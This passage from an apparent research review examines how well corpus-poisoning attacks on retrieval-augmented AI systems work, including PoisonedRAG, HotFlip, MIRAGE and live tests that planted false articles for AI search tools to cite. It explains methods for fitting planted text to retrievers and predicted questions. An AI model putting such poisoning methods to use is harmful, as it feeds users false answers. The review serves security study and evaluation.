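The last row comes from *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which plants flawed code for an assistant that retrieves programming examples. Rewording lowered the average similarity between the requests and the planted items from 0.77 to 0.72, but all 85 items stayed in the top three because no legitimate item was similar enough to the requests to displace them.

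The fourth test had a very different result. Hu and colleagues also reworded the questions for the four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, and these lost 40% to 50% of their success. The results probably differ because the attacks had different margins for error. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, and on Natural Questions rewording reduced the planted share of the results only from 96% to 83%, so planted passages still filled about four of five places. Hu and colleagues allowed one text, which the system might already have cut in two. An attack that barely reaches the results is more likely to fail when the question is reworded.

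When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the target question from PoisonedRAG's passages, 93% of the passages were still retrieved. In a similar test by Zou and colleagues on Natural Questions, planted passages without the question filled only 48% of the places in the retrieved results. The two studies scored similarity differently and used slightly different measures. Both results suggest that including the question's exact words helps an attacker but is not essential, and that how much it helps depends on the retriever and the rest of the corpus.

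Poisoning may succeed less often when a search agent rewrites the question. Zou and colleagues tested their black-box attack on an agent that writes its own search queries, often several in a row, before it answers. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. The agent also reasoned between searches, so the lower rates cannot be attributed to the changed wording alone.

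### Choosing the right question

In all these experiments, the attacker takes the user's question from the benchmark, so the success rates apply only when an attacker has predicted the question correctly. If *c* is the chance that a user's question is close enough to the target for the planted text to be retrieved, and *s* is the success rate on such questions, the chance of misleading that user is *c* × *s*. The studies measure *s* but not *c*. If *s* is 90% and the target is close enough to 5% of users' questions, the attacker would mislead 4.5% of users.

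The rewording tests do not fill this gap. In the PoisonedRAG test, GPT-4 reworded the known question and kept its meaning. A real user might ask something broader, add personal details, or combine two questions, and rewording the attacker's question will not produce that full range. There is some evidence that planted passages, which work for questions close to their target, rarely reach the results when the attacker's prediction is completely wrong. Zou and colleagues ran 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and planted passages reached the results for 0.3% of them in the black-box test and 0.9% in the white-box test. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* found no such cases among 100 unrelated questions.

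The assumption that an attacker knows the exact question is more realistic for some questions than for others. A request for a company's customer service number or the name of its chief executive has few natural wordings, and an attacker could list most of them. Someone asking whether to trust that company could phrase the question in hundreds of ways. Chen and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for making this assumption, and their own attacker does not know the exact question.

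## Experiments in which the attacker has a sample of the questions

An attacker who cannot predict a question word for word may still know what kinds of things people ask. Large collections of real questions are public, and MS MARCO alone has about half a million that people typed into a search engine. In this section's experiments, the attacker fits planted passages to a sample of questions, and the researchers test the passages on questions outside that sample. Most of the experiments measure only retrieval, so the percentages below are retrieval success rates unless the text mentions answers.

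### Passages fitted to thousands of questions

Zhong and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They grouped similar training questions from Natural Questions and built one passage for each group, swapping words to bring the passage's embedding closer to those of the group's questions. The swapping technique, HotFlip, uses the retriever's internals to predict which swaps will help, so the attack is white-box. They added the passages to a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and searched it with 3,452 held-out questions.

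The attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, which learned from raw text without example questions, a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the held-out questions. With a version of DPR, which learns from pairs of questions and relevant passages, a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 0.0% of them, and planting 50 raised the rate to 18.8%. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the rate was at least 50% for every dense retriever tested.

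Most of these passages were strings of unrelated words with no message. Zhong and colleagues also tried passages that had to begin with a conspiracy claim. When they added one such passage, Contriever returned it for 11.7% of the questions, and when they added ten, it returned at least one for 59.6%. Without the claim, the rates were 84.2% and 98.1%. The claim probably lowers the rates because it takes up part of a short passage and is unrelated to most of the questions.

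Passages fitted to one collection also worked on others. Zhong and colleagues took 50 passages fitted to Natural Questions and added them unchanged to corpora on other subjects. Contriever returned at least one of them for 94.1% of questions about finance, 97.2% of questions from the website Quora and 76.1% of searches for scientific papers.

The attack may have carried over because the collections contain similar questions. To check this, the researchers gave each test question only one planted passage, the one that best matched the most similar training question. If similarity explained the carry-over, this passage should have done almost as well as all 50. But success fell to 74.5% on finance and 25.2% on scientific papers. For many questions, the retriever had therefore returned passages fitted to quite different ones. This may happen only with Contriever, the one retriever in this test.

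The passages almost never worked on a retriever other than the one they were built for. The success rate was below 0.5% between closely related models, such as Contriever and Contriever-MS (a version with further training on MS MARCO), and zero between unrelated models. BM25 returned none of the passages built for Contriever. An attempt to build passages for BM25 itself also failed, because the method ended up repeating a single common word.

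### The 2025 reproduction

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code. The table compares their results on Natural Questions with the original ones. Their one-passage figures are averages of five runs, and their 50-passage figures come from single runs.

| Retriever | One passage: original | One passage: reproduction | 50 passages: original | 50 passages: reproduction |
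|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

Li and colleagues reproduced the general pattern, with one large exception. In their experiments, a single passage reached the top 20 results of Contriever-MS for 48.4% of the questions, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. They suspect a typing error in the original and asked about it, but had received no reply. A single typing error cannot fully explain the difference, because they also found higher rates for this model with more passages. On MS MARCO, 50 passages succeeded for 95.3% of the questions in the reproduction and 34.9% in the original. For the DPR model trained on Natural Questions,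 they found lower rates than the original paper, which widened the gap between it and the Contriever models.

The researchers also cut the computing time for one passage from about four hours to 15 minutes by targeting the average embedding of a batch of questions instead of each question separately. Success rates stayed similar. They then tested passages built for each of seven retrievers on the others, where most success rates were 0.0%.

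Some later papers report much higher success rates on smaller corpora. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) cut the corpus to 10,000 passages and reported that one passage reached ANCE's top 20 for 80.9% of held-out Natural Questions queries. HotFlip succeeded 65.7% of the time on this small corpus, compared with 1.0% on the full corpus in both earlier studies. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the lack of competing passages is probably the main reason for the gap. Contriever was so easy to attack on the small corpus that even a baseline using random word changes succeeded 80.2% of the time.

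### From a known question to a known topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the most extensive tests with samples of questions. They attacked nine retrievers on the full MS MARCO corpus of 8.8 million passages and counted planted passages only when they appeared in the top 10. Their attacker also had white-box access. Every planted passage had to open with a message chosen in advance, such as an insult or a harsh opinion, followed by text tuned to the questions.

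They also required the attack to work as ordinary text. A retriever splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Zhong and colleagues' method can produce token sequences that no written text would yield. When such a passage is published as text, the retriever splits it into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. With this restriction and an opening message, 100 passages made with the older method reached Contriever's top 10 for only 4.4% of held-out MS MARCO questions. Zhong and colleagues had reported 98.6% for 50 passages, counting the top 20. Their figures therefore apply to an attacker with more control than someone who can only post text, and the same is probably true of the reproduction, which used their code.

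Ben-Tov and Sharif first gave the attacker the exact question. For each of 50 questions, they planted one passage containing a toxic statement unrelated to the question, and the passage ranked first every time in all nine retrievers. The statement alone never reached the top 10. With a copy of the question added, it reached the top 10 for 31% to 96% of the questions, depending on the retriever. Copying the question worked better in PoisonedRAG, where the false text was about the question's subject. Here the unrelated statement made the passage as a whole less similar to the question.

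They then tested attacks that each targeted a single topic. They chose eight topics, including Harry Potter, the iPhone, vaccines, mortgages and Boston, and collected between 116 and 494 real questions on each. They gave the attacker half of the questions and tested the attack on the other half. The table shows the results for ten planted passages per topic, averaged over the eight topics. Its last column shows the results of a separate test with questions on all subjects.

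| Retriever | Sample on one topic, 10 passages | Broad sample, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 26.5% | 0.5% |

On six of the nine retrievers, ten planted passages, about 0.0001% of the corpus, reached the top 10 for more than half of the held-out questions on the topic. The average share of questions was 64% across all nine retrievers, or 54% without the two Contriever models. At least one planted passage also reached the top 100 for nearly every question on every retriever. In systems that pass a long list of candidates to a reranker, the reranker would then have to push the planted passage down.

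Some held-out questions closely resembled ones the attacker had seen, which made them easier targets. To measure this effect, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of held-out questions least similar to the attacker's sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone questions and from 72% to 59% for mortgage questions, so the passages did reach questions that were not near-copies. The test is still easier than reaching everyone interested in a subject, because the researchers selected questions by the topic word, which leaves out questions about home loans that don't use the word "mortgage".

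A passage also needed more than relevant text to rank this well. In one comparison on E5, the attacker could see the best search result for each sample question, and a language model summarized those results into ten passages that carried the same opening message. The summaries reached the top 10 for 18% of held-out questions about Harry Potter and 2% of those about mortgages, compared with 81% and 72% for the tuned passages. Passages filled with sample questions reached it for 5% and 1%.

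The attack also worked on newer kinds of retrievers. With ten passages per topic, it succeeded for 53% of held-out questions on GTE-ModernBERT, 43% on a small Qwen3 embedding model and 20% on Stella, a larger model. Qwen3 and Stella are built on large language models. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that more computation would raise the attack's success rate on Stella, since they had not adapted their method to models of its size.

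### Questions on every subject

In the broad test, the attacker had 25,000 real questions on all kinds of subjects and could plant 100 passages. The researchers tested the passages on about 7,000 other questions. Four retrievers returned a planted passage for 5% to 20% of these questions, three for less than 5%, and the two Contriever models for more than half (last column of the table). Ben-Tov and Sharif summarize the result as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range.

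A low rate in this test can still mean many affected users. With E5, a planted passage appeared for 9.5% of questions across all subjects, which would be 95,000 out of a million searches. But the attacker can't choose which questions those are, so ten passages on the right topic would be more effective for promoting a specific message.

Success rates also depend on the collection. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the broad test on Natural Questions with four of the retrievers, the success rate rose from 9.5% to 45.4% on E5 and from 12.9% to 41.3% on ANCE, but only from 0.9% to 3.7% on MiniLM. They attribute the rise to MS MARCO's questions being harder to cover than those in Natural Questions. The Natural Questions corpus is also less than a third as large, so the attacker has fewer legitimate passages to outrank.

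Better optimization could probably raise the success rates for broad samples, which are low partly because text with the right embedding is hard to find. In the simulated ideal attack, where planted vectors sit exactly at the centers of the question groups, the success rate on MS MARCO was 47.1% for E5 and 81.1% for Arctic. Real text achieved only about a fifth of those rates with both models, a much smaller share than with a single topic.

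### A chat application and an invented phone

Two case studies tested the attack in more realistic conditions. In the first, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that answers from a user's own documents. They inserted ten planted passages at random places in the first book, and the application split the text into chunks without any adjustment by the researchers. They had built these passages earlier from web search questions about Harry Potter, and the passages began with a hostile opinion of him. A language model wrote 20 new questions about how the books portray the character.

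| Corpus | Questions that returned the message in the top 3 | Answers that turned negative |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | none | 0% |
| Books with the plain message added | 5% | 0% |
| Books with the tuned passages added | 65% | 35% |

The control in the middle row is a plain message with the same content about Harry Potter as the tuned passages, so the difference in retrieval comes from the tuning. The tuned passages still worked after being cut up and mixed with the surrounding story, and they also worked on questions and a corpus that were not used to build them.

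The 35% comes from a very small sample, seven answers out of 20, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%. The books may also be an easy corpus to attack. The application's default retriever, MiniLM, was one of the hardest to attack in the main tests, yet the tuned passages reached the top three for 65% of the questions. Novels contain few passages that directly answer a question such as whether the hero is egotistic, so few passages competed with the planted text.

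The attacker faced much stronger competition in the second case study, in which the researchers invented a phone brand and tried to promote it to people asking which phone to buy. They had a language model write 150 questions that buyers might ask, and gave the attacker half of them. They also added 200 passages promoting real brands to the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. Some of the added passages directly answered questions like the buyers'. The retriever was E5.

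Ten tuned passages containing an advertisement for the invented phone reached the top 10 for 76.2% of the held-out questions, while ten plain copies of the advertisement reached it for none. The iPhone appeared about as often as the invented phone, but some 115,000 passages in the corpus mentioned the iPhone or related keywords. The attack reduced the iPhone's share of questions only slightly, from 77.5% to 75.0%, and the Google Pixel's from 68.8% to 65.0%. The Samsung Galaxy's share stayed at 82.5%.

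The tuning may be less necessary than the 0% for plain text suggests. The advertisement was a joke about a phone that deletes its owner's photos and did not resemble an answer to a buyer's question. A marketer would write text that did resemble one, but the experiment did not test untuned text of that kind for the invented brand. One language model also wrote all the buyers' questions, so the held-out ones may resemble the attacker's sample more closely than real shoppers' questions would. The study measured only search results, not whether an AI assistant would recommend the phone.

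### Why Contriever overstates the risk

Ben-Tov and Sharif note that earlier studies of corpus poisoning, including PoisonedRAG, often relied on Contriever. In their tests with a broad sample of questions, the attack succeeded on Contriever five times as often as on the most vulnerable retriever outside its family, and nearly 200 times as often as on the least vulnerable.

Contriever also stands out among newer models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used HotFlip to attack Contriever and seven other retrievers, six of which are built on large language models. They planted 50 passages fitted to training questions and looked for them in the top 20 results for held-out questions.

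| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Experiments on Contriever also make it hard to tell how much the attacker's knowledge of the questions matters, because passages built without any questions can reach most users too. In the 2025 reproduction, the researchers built such passages by fitting them to groups of passages from the corpus. The number they added was 0.01% of the corpus size, or about one passage in a collection of 8,674 and six in a collection of 57,638. These passages reached the top 20 results of both Contriever models for more than 80% of the questions in each collection,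 but had almost no effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a more recent retriever. Contriever's dot-product scoring favors long vectors, and the planted vectors were about five times as long as normal ones.

The low rates for the newer retrievers do not prove that they are safe, because HotFlip is a weak attack by current standards and a stronger one may succeed where it fails. On Qwen3, HotFlip reached 0.3% of MS MARCO questions with 50 passages, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's method reached 43% with ten passages on a model from the same family. The second figure comes from the easier single-topic task, so the two are not directly comparable, but it shows that a model in this family is vulnerable to a more focused attack.

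### What white-box access leaves unanswered

A white-box attacker knows exactly which retriever the target uses, and fitted passages depend heavily on that knowledge. In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested the passages built for each of their eight retrievers on the other seven, and success stayed below 1% in every case, even on Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger attack carried over somewhat better, but mostly between related models, such as the two Contrievers, the two versions of MPNet, and Arctic and E5. Success was lower still when the passages targeted a broad range of questions.

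An attacker might get around this by finding out which retriever a system uses. If the software has a published default, as OpenWebUI does, the attacker can look it up. For closed systems, *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) studies whether an outsider can identify the model. The test covers 53 embedding models. The attacker has access to 19 and should classify the other 34 as unknown.

An attacker who knows which embedding model a system uses may not need to examine the model's internals. Companies sell online access to embedding models, and customers can send any text and get back its embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, attacked a proprietary OpenAI model using only this kind of access. They had 61 sample questions, planted ten passages and tested on 62 other questions. The attack succeeded for 72% to 76% of them, both on this model and on E5. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*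 (2026) also needed only black-box access to the embedding model, and found that newer, larger and proprietary models were no safer than small open ones. Its method calls the model up to 150,000 times. The operator of the victim's search system would probably notice that many requests, but an attacker could send them to the embedding service as a paying customer, without touching the victim's system.

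The failure to transfer between retrievers may also be specific to one style of attack. *VerTox* (2026) trained a small language model against one retriever to write planted passages. On a stronger retriever not used in training, these passages had an average success score over eight collections of between 0.74 and 0.82, depending on the language model. Passages made with HotFlip scored 0.00, and those written by a larger language model that was only prompted scored 0.54. VerTox's passages also worked against a closed commercial embedding model and against rerankers. Confundo's passages also ranked well in unfamiliar retrievers, but each targeted a known question, so they do not show that fluent text can cover a whole topic on an unknown retriever.

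The main white-box tests also used a single dense retriever for search, so they do not show how the passages would rank in a hybrid system or after reranking. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages contain many words from their topic, which might raise their BM25 scores in a hybrid search.

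## Experiments in which the attacker has to guess the questions

Most potential attackers have no record of what users ask. They can only guess the questions, or generate them with a language model, and write a document to match. Whether this works depends on how closely the guessed questions resemble the real ones and on what else the attacker knows.

### One false document and a set of imagined questions

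Chen and colleagues tested such an attack, called MIRAGE, and presented it at the security conference CCS in November 2026. The attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical abstract. A language model generates questions that users, from novices to experts, might ask about it, then writes a false version of the document to suit those questions. The attacker doesn't know which retriever or language model the target uses, so they use other models as substitutes when revising the text. The attacker adds one document and never sends the target system a question.

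The tests covered biomedical papers, company financial reports and news events, with 1,000 trials on each. In every trial, the researchers added one false document to a clean index, asked a benchmark question that had not been used to create the document, and then removed the document. The target system retrieved five documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large dense retriever, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answer. In the single-fact version, the attacker falsified the fact that the question was about. In the whole-document version, one false document had to work for questions about any of its facts.

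Chen and colleagues count attack success only in trials where the retriever returned the false document, so the last column multiplies their rates by the retrieval success rates to give the success rate over all questions.

| Version | Collection | False document in the top five | False answers when retrieved | False answers over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Biomedical | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
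| | Financial | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| | News | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Whole document | Biomedical | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| | Financial | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| | News | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

An attacker who picked the right fact misled the system on most questions without seeing any of them. When one document had to cover many facts, the attack worked on fewer than one question in five. On news, the retriever still returned the attacker's document for nearly 90% of the questions, but the system seldom gave a false answer. News documents in this collection average about 8,300 characters, so a single false claim is probably easy for the language model to miss.

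The researchers also gave the imagined questions to six earlier attacks. One was the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which normally copies the exact question into the passage but here had to use an imagined one. In the single-fact tests, the retriever returned its documents for 69.6% of the biomedical questions, 93.1% of the financial ones and 99.9% of those on news, all within seven percentage points of MIRAGE. But these documents were less persuasive than MIRAGE's, and the system gave false answers to 39%, 83% and 54% of all questions, respectively. In the whole-document test on financial reports, the two attacks were almost equal, at 16.8% for PoisonedRAG and 17.3% for MIRAGE. MIRAGE's advantage therefore comes much more from how it writes the false text than from how it uses the guesses.

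The attacker doesn't need an especially large language model either. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the document, the false answer appeared in 69% of the cases where the retriever returned it, compared with 78% for a 120-billion-parameter model.

### How much the guesses add

Chen and colleagues built up the attack in stages on the single-fact biomedical test to see what each part contributes. A basic false document reached the top five for 47.2% of the questions. Organizing the document around the source's main claims, still without imagined questions, raised this to 60.4%. The stages that use imagined questions raised it to 80.3%. A final revision for persuasiveness lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised the share of all questions with a false answer from 49% to 59%.

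The guesses therefore added about 20 points to a baseline of 60. Even without them, a false document on the right subject ranked for most of the questions about it, as a relevant document should. The experiment didn't test an attacker who knew the real question, so it doesn't show how much guessing reduces retrieval.

The researchers also measured how close the guesses were to the real questions. In the single-fact version, the average cosine similarity between a held-out question and the questions guessed for the same fact was 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the closest set of questions guessed for any other trial. In the whole-document version, the figures were 0.69 and 0.45. This confirms that the guesses were about the right subject, as expected of a model that had just read the document. It is weak evidence that they resemble what people type, because stiff, overlong questions on the right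 subject would also pass this test.

### What the attacker still knows

Chen and colleagues say their attacker has no prior knowledge of the questions or even their topic. But the source document supplies the topic, and in the single-fact version the language model also receives the correct answer and generates questions that would lead to it.

The whole-document version comes closer to real uncertainty, because the attacker doesn't know which fact the user will ask about. On biomedical questions, attack success fell from 59% to 19%. Some of that drop may instead be because a document with many false claims is harder to write convincingly than a document with one. The attacker doesn't have to guess the subject in either version.

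In the main tests, the attacker also has the same document that the target system holds. In an appendix, the researchers started the attack from a paraphrase and left the original in the index. Single-fact retrieval fell from 75.7% to 72.6%, and the share of all questions with a false answer fell from 59% to 52%. In the whole-document version, that share fell from 19% to 17%. However, a paraphrase contains the same facts as the original. The test does not cover an attacker who starts from an independent article on the same subject, which might emphasize different facts and use different terms.

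The planted documents had little competition from accurate ones. The biomedical collection had about 40,100 documents, the news collection 3,110 and the financial collection 2,110, compared with 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. In another appendix test on the biomedical collection, the researchers added up to four more documents containing the same correct information. With all four added, the single-fact attack produced false answers in 63% of the cases where the retriever returned the planted document, down from 78%. The retriever also returned the planted document less often, so the attack succeeded on less than 48% of all questions. It would probably do worse still on a subject that hundreds of reliable pages cover.

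Planting more documents has the opposite effect. With five planted documents in the index, the single-fact attack produced false answers 90% of the time when the retriever returned one. That is at least 68% of all biomedical questions.

### Generated questions about a whole topic

An attacker can also use a language model to generate questions about a whole topic, such as mortgages. In an appendix, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the samples of real questions in their single-topic attacks with about 250 questions per topic written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then tuned passages to these questions with the same white-box method and tested the passages on real questions.

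They report that this attack occasionally did about as well as the one based on real questions, which implies that it often did worse. The results depended heavily on the quality of the generated set, but they conclude that an attacker could do without real questions with extra effort. Guessing was somewhat easier in this setup than it would be in practice, because the language model received three example questions per topic and had to include the topic word in every question it wrote. The researchers had used the same word to select the real questions for the test.

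### Attacks that use no questions

An attacker can also skip the guessing and work from documents alone. If a document ranks first for some question, another text with nearly the same embedding should rank high for it too. Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, used this idea against SimLM, a dense retriever whose internals their attacker knows. The attacker takes an existing document and generates text with a similar embedding but different words. The result makes little sense to a reader, but the aim is to clutter the search results, not to spread a claim.

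In their first test, the researchers took up to 100 questions from each of six collections and targeted the document that ranked first for each question. The generated text reached the top 10 for 32% to 50% of the questions, depending on the collection. HotFlip, the older word-swapping technique, reached the top 10 for 45% to 77% when aimed at the same documents, but it took about four times as long on average and its text was much less natural. The paper describes the two methods as comparable, which fits their top-50 results better than their top-10 results.

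This study uses an unusual definition of success, in which an attack on a ranking succeeds if the planted text outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document, however far down that document is. In a collection with about 95 relevant documents per question, the success rate was 98.4%, although the planted text reached the top 10 for only 43.4% of the questions. On questions from the website Quora, with fewer than two relevant documents each, the success rate was 4.3%, and the text reached the top 10 for 32.0%. The top-10 figures are more suitable for comparison with other studies.

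This attacker never sees a question, but the researchers used the test questions to choose the target documents. The test therefore assumes that the attacker has found a document that ranks first for something people will ask. In a second test without this assumption, the researchers grouped the corpus into clusters, targeted the document nearest the center of each cluster, and searched with all the test questions. The attack was more successful with more planted documents, and it did best on Touché-2020, which has 19 relevant documents per question. The researchers suggest that the number of relevant documents explains the Touché-2020 result, and their definition of success may also contribute to it.

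Such an attacker needs to know the corpus instead of the questions. That may be practical for someone attacking a public encyclopedia, whose text anyone can download, but not for an outsider attacking a company's private files.

### Why readable text works on unfamiliar retrievers

In MIRAGE's main results, the attacker revised the documents with one retriever, BGE-M3, but the target used another. Other pairings gave similar results. Documents revised with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached the top five in BGE-M3 for 75.1% of the single-fact biomedical questions. The documents' persuasiveness also carried over between language models. When they were revised using feedback from gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer in 85.9% of the cases where the retriever returned them.

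The word strings that Zhong and colleagues built in 2023 almost never transferred to other models, because they depended on the quirks of one model. MIRAGE's documents are readable text about the question's subject, which any retriever that works well has learned to place near the question.

The earlier attacks that Chen and colleagues tested support this explanation. One evolves strings of words to match the imagined questions in a stand-in retriever. In the single-fact tests, the target retriever returned its documents for 0.8% of the biomedical questions and 6.2% of the news questions. An adaptation of Zhong and colleagues' method reached 66.0% and 98.3% on the same questions, even though the target retriever differed from the stand-in. Its documents produced false answers in more than a third of the cases where they were retrieved, so they must have contained the false claim as well as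 the optimized words. That relevant text probably accounts for much of the difference in retrieval rates.

Li, Lupart and colleagues found something similar when they moved their generated texts from SimLM to four other ranking models. Their method transferred better than HotFlip on most collections, and they suspect this is because its text is more natural. A crude baseline that replaced 30% of a document's words at random transferred best. Its texts were still largely about the right subject because the other words were unchanged.

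The MIRAGE results are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because Zhong and colleagues tried to cover questions on every subject with a small set of passages, whereas each MIRAGE document has to match questions about one source. Readable text has transferred well for narrow targets, but these experiments don't show that it could cover a broad range of subjects on an unknown retriever.

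Hybrid search and reranking made little difference to MIRAGE. When Chen and colleagues combined the dense retriever with BM25, the false document reached the top five for 73.8% of the single-fact biomedical questions, down from 75.7% with dense retrieval alone. With a reranker, the figure was 72.6%. In both cases, about 57% of all questions received a false answer, down from 59%. A document that discusses the right subject in ordinary language shares many words with questions about it, which also helps it in a BM25 search.

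### How model-written questions differ from real ones

The held-out questions in the MIRAGE tests come from benchmarks and may not resemble what people type into a search box. Researchers who evaluate search systems have a related problem when they lack real questions. They often test with generated ones instead, and several have measured the difference between generated and real questions.

Real users' queries are much shorter than those generated by language models. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) compared 118,098 queries from six language models with 15,304 queries that people had typed on a British car marketplace. The generated queries averaged 17.6 words and the real ones 4.8. Nearly half of the real queries had only one or two words, often just a make and model, compared with fewer than 1% of the generated ones. Recruited volunteers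 also wrote longer queries than real users, averaging 14.3 words.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found a similar gap in the logs of a Danish RAG system, where 1,000 real queries averaged 7.0 words and 1,000 generated ones averaged 21.5. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. Rewriting the generated queries as keywords cut their average length to 6.5 words, but single-word queries still made up 0.2% of them, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. Real queries were also shorter than generated ones in the small test collection studied in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025).

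Simulated queries can match real ones in length but use different words, which can change what a search returns. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes earlier work in which simulated queries had the statistical properties of real ones but used very different terms. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the same descriptions of 100 information needs that crowd workers had earlier used to write queries. They compared the search results for the two sets of queries on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the models' instructions. Most of these searches used word-matching methods such as BM25, and a dense retriever might be less sensitive to the choice of words.

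The same study found that models use terms a user would learn only from the answer. For a question about the symptoms of mad cow disease in humans, a model named the variants of the underlying brain disease, which no crowd worker had done. An automatic test classified about 7% of the specific concepts in the generated queries as such terms, and human reviewers agreed with about two-thirds of a sample. The share rose to 8–10% when the models had seen extracts or key terms from relevant documents. MIRAGE's language model similarly receives the source document before it generates any questions. In the study, however, these terms explained very little of the overall difference in search results.

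Imagining different kinds of users, as MIRAGE does, doesn't necessarily make the generated queries more realistic. Ventirozos and colleagues measured how far generated queries were from real ones in embedding space. When they only assigned personalities to the imagined users, the queries were slightly farther from the real ones than those generated from a plain instruction. Instructions to imitate the clipped grammar of web searches brought the queries closer, and combining these instructions with personalities brought them closest. These personas described character traits, while MIRAGE's describe ways of looking for information, so the result may not apply to MIRAGE.

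### What the differences mean for an attacker

The MIRAGE test questions average between 57 and 95 characters, depending on the collection, while the MS MARCO questions, which people typed into a search engine, average 33. The MIRAGE questions may therefore be easier for a language model to anticipate than real users' questions.

The attack may not do worse on short queries, because they also make it harder for a retriever to find the honest documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for a Warsaw university faculty with 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students had supplied in a survey. The right source was in the top five for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the retriever, but for only 53% to 55% of the student questions that had a suitable source. A planted document has less competition when the retriever misses the right page.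 Testing MIRAGE's documents with queries from search logs would show which effect is larger.

The gap may also be smaller for AI assistants that write their own search queries, because a language model then writes both the attacker's guesses and the queries that reach the retriever. The two might resemble each other more than either resembles what the user typed. These studies did not test this.

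An attacker can use a language model to generate many questions about a document, but predicting which documents people will need may be harder than guessing how they will word their questions. In the university study, the generated questions were spread over 165 sources, and the three most common sources accounted for 15% of the questions. The student questions that had a suitable source drew on only 53 sources, and the top three accounted for 44%. The academic calendar alone answered a quarter of these student questions, but none of the 1,851 generated questions fell into the academic calendar category. Kucia and Gawlik also found that generating more questions mainly spread them over more documents and added few new kinds of request.

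## Tests on live AI search tools

Unlike most laboratory attacks, an attack on a live AI search tool works only if a search engine finds and ranks the planted page and the tool then chooses it over other pages. Two research groups have measured how often this happens by publishing false but harmless content and asking public AI search tools about it. Another group simulated the process by altering real search results before they reached open-source research agents.

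### An invented concept and two harder topics

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten tools: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on public websites, nine on each of three topics: an invented spaceflight technology called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every day for a week, they asked each tool five questions per topic.

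The articles contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognize their own content in an answer. Before posting the articles, they checked that neither the AI tools nor ordinary web searches returned these details. They counted links to the articles separately from planted details in the text of an answer, because a tool can cite a page without using its content.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article, from the tool's first citation onward | Answers repeating a planted detail, from the tool's first citation onward |
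|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

These percentages exclude tools that never cited an article on the topic and, for the other tools, the days before their first citation. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. If each topic accounted for a third of the answers, the tools cited an article in about 39% of answers on the invented concept, 9% on the keyboard and 5% on the debate.

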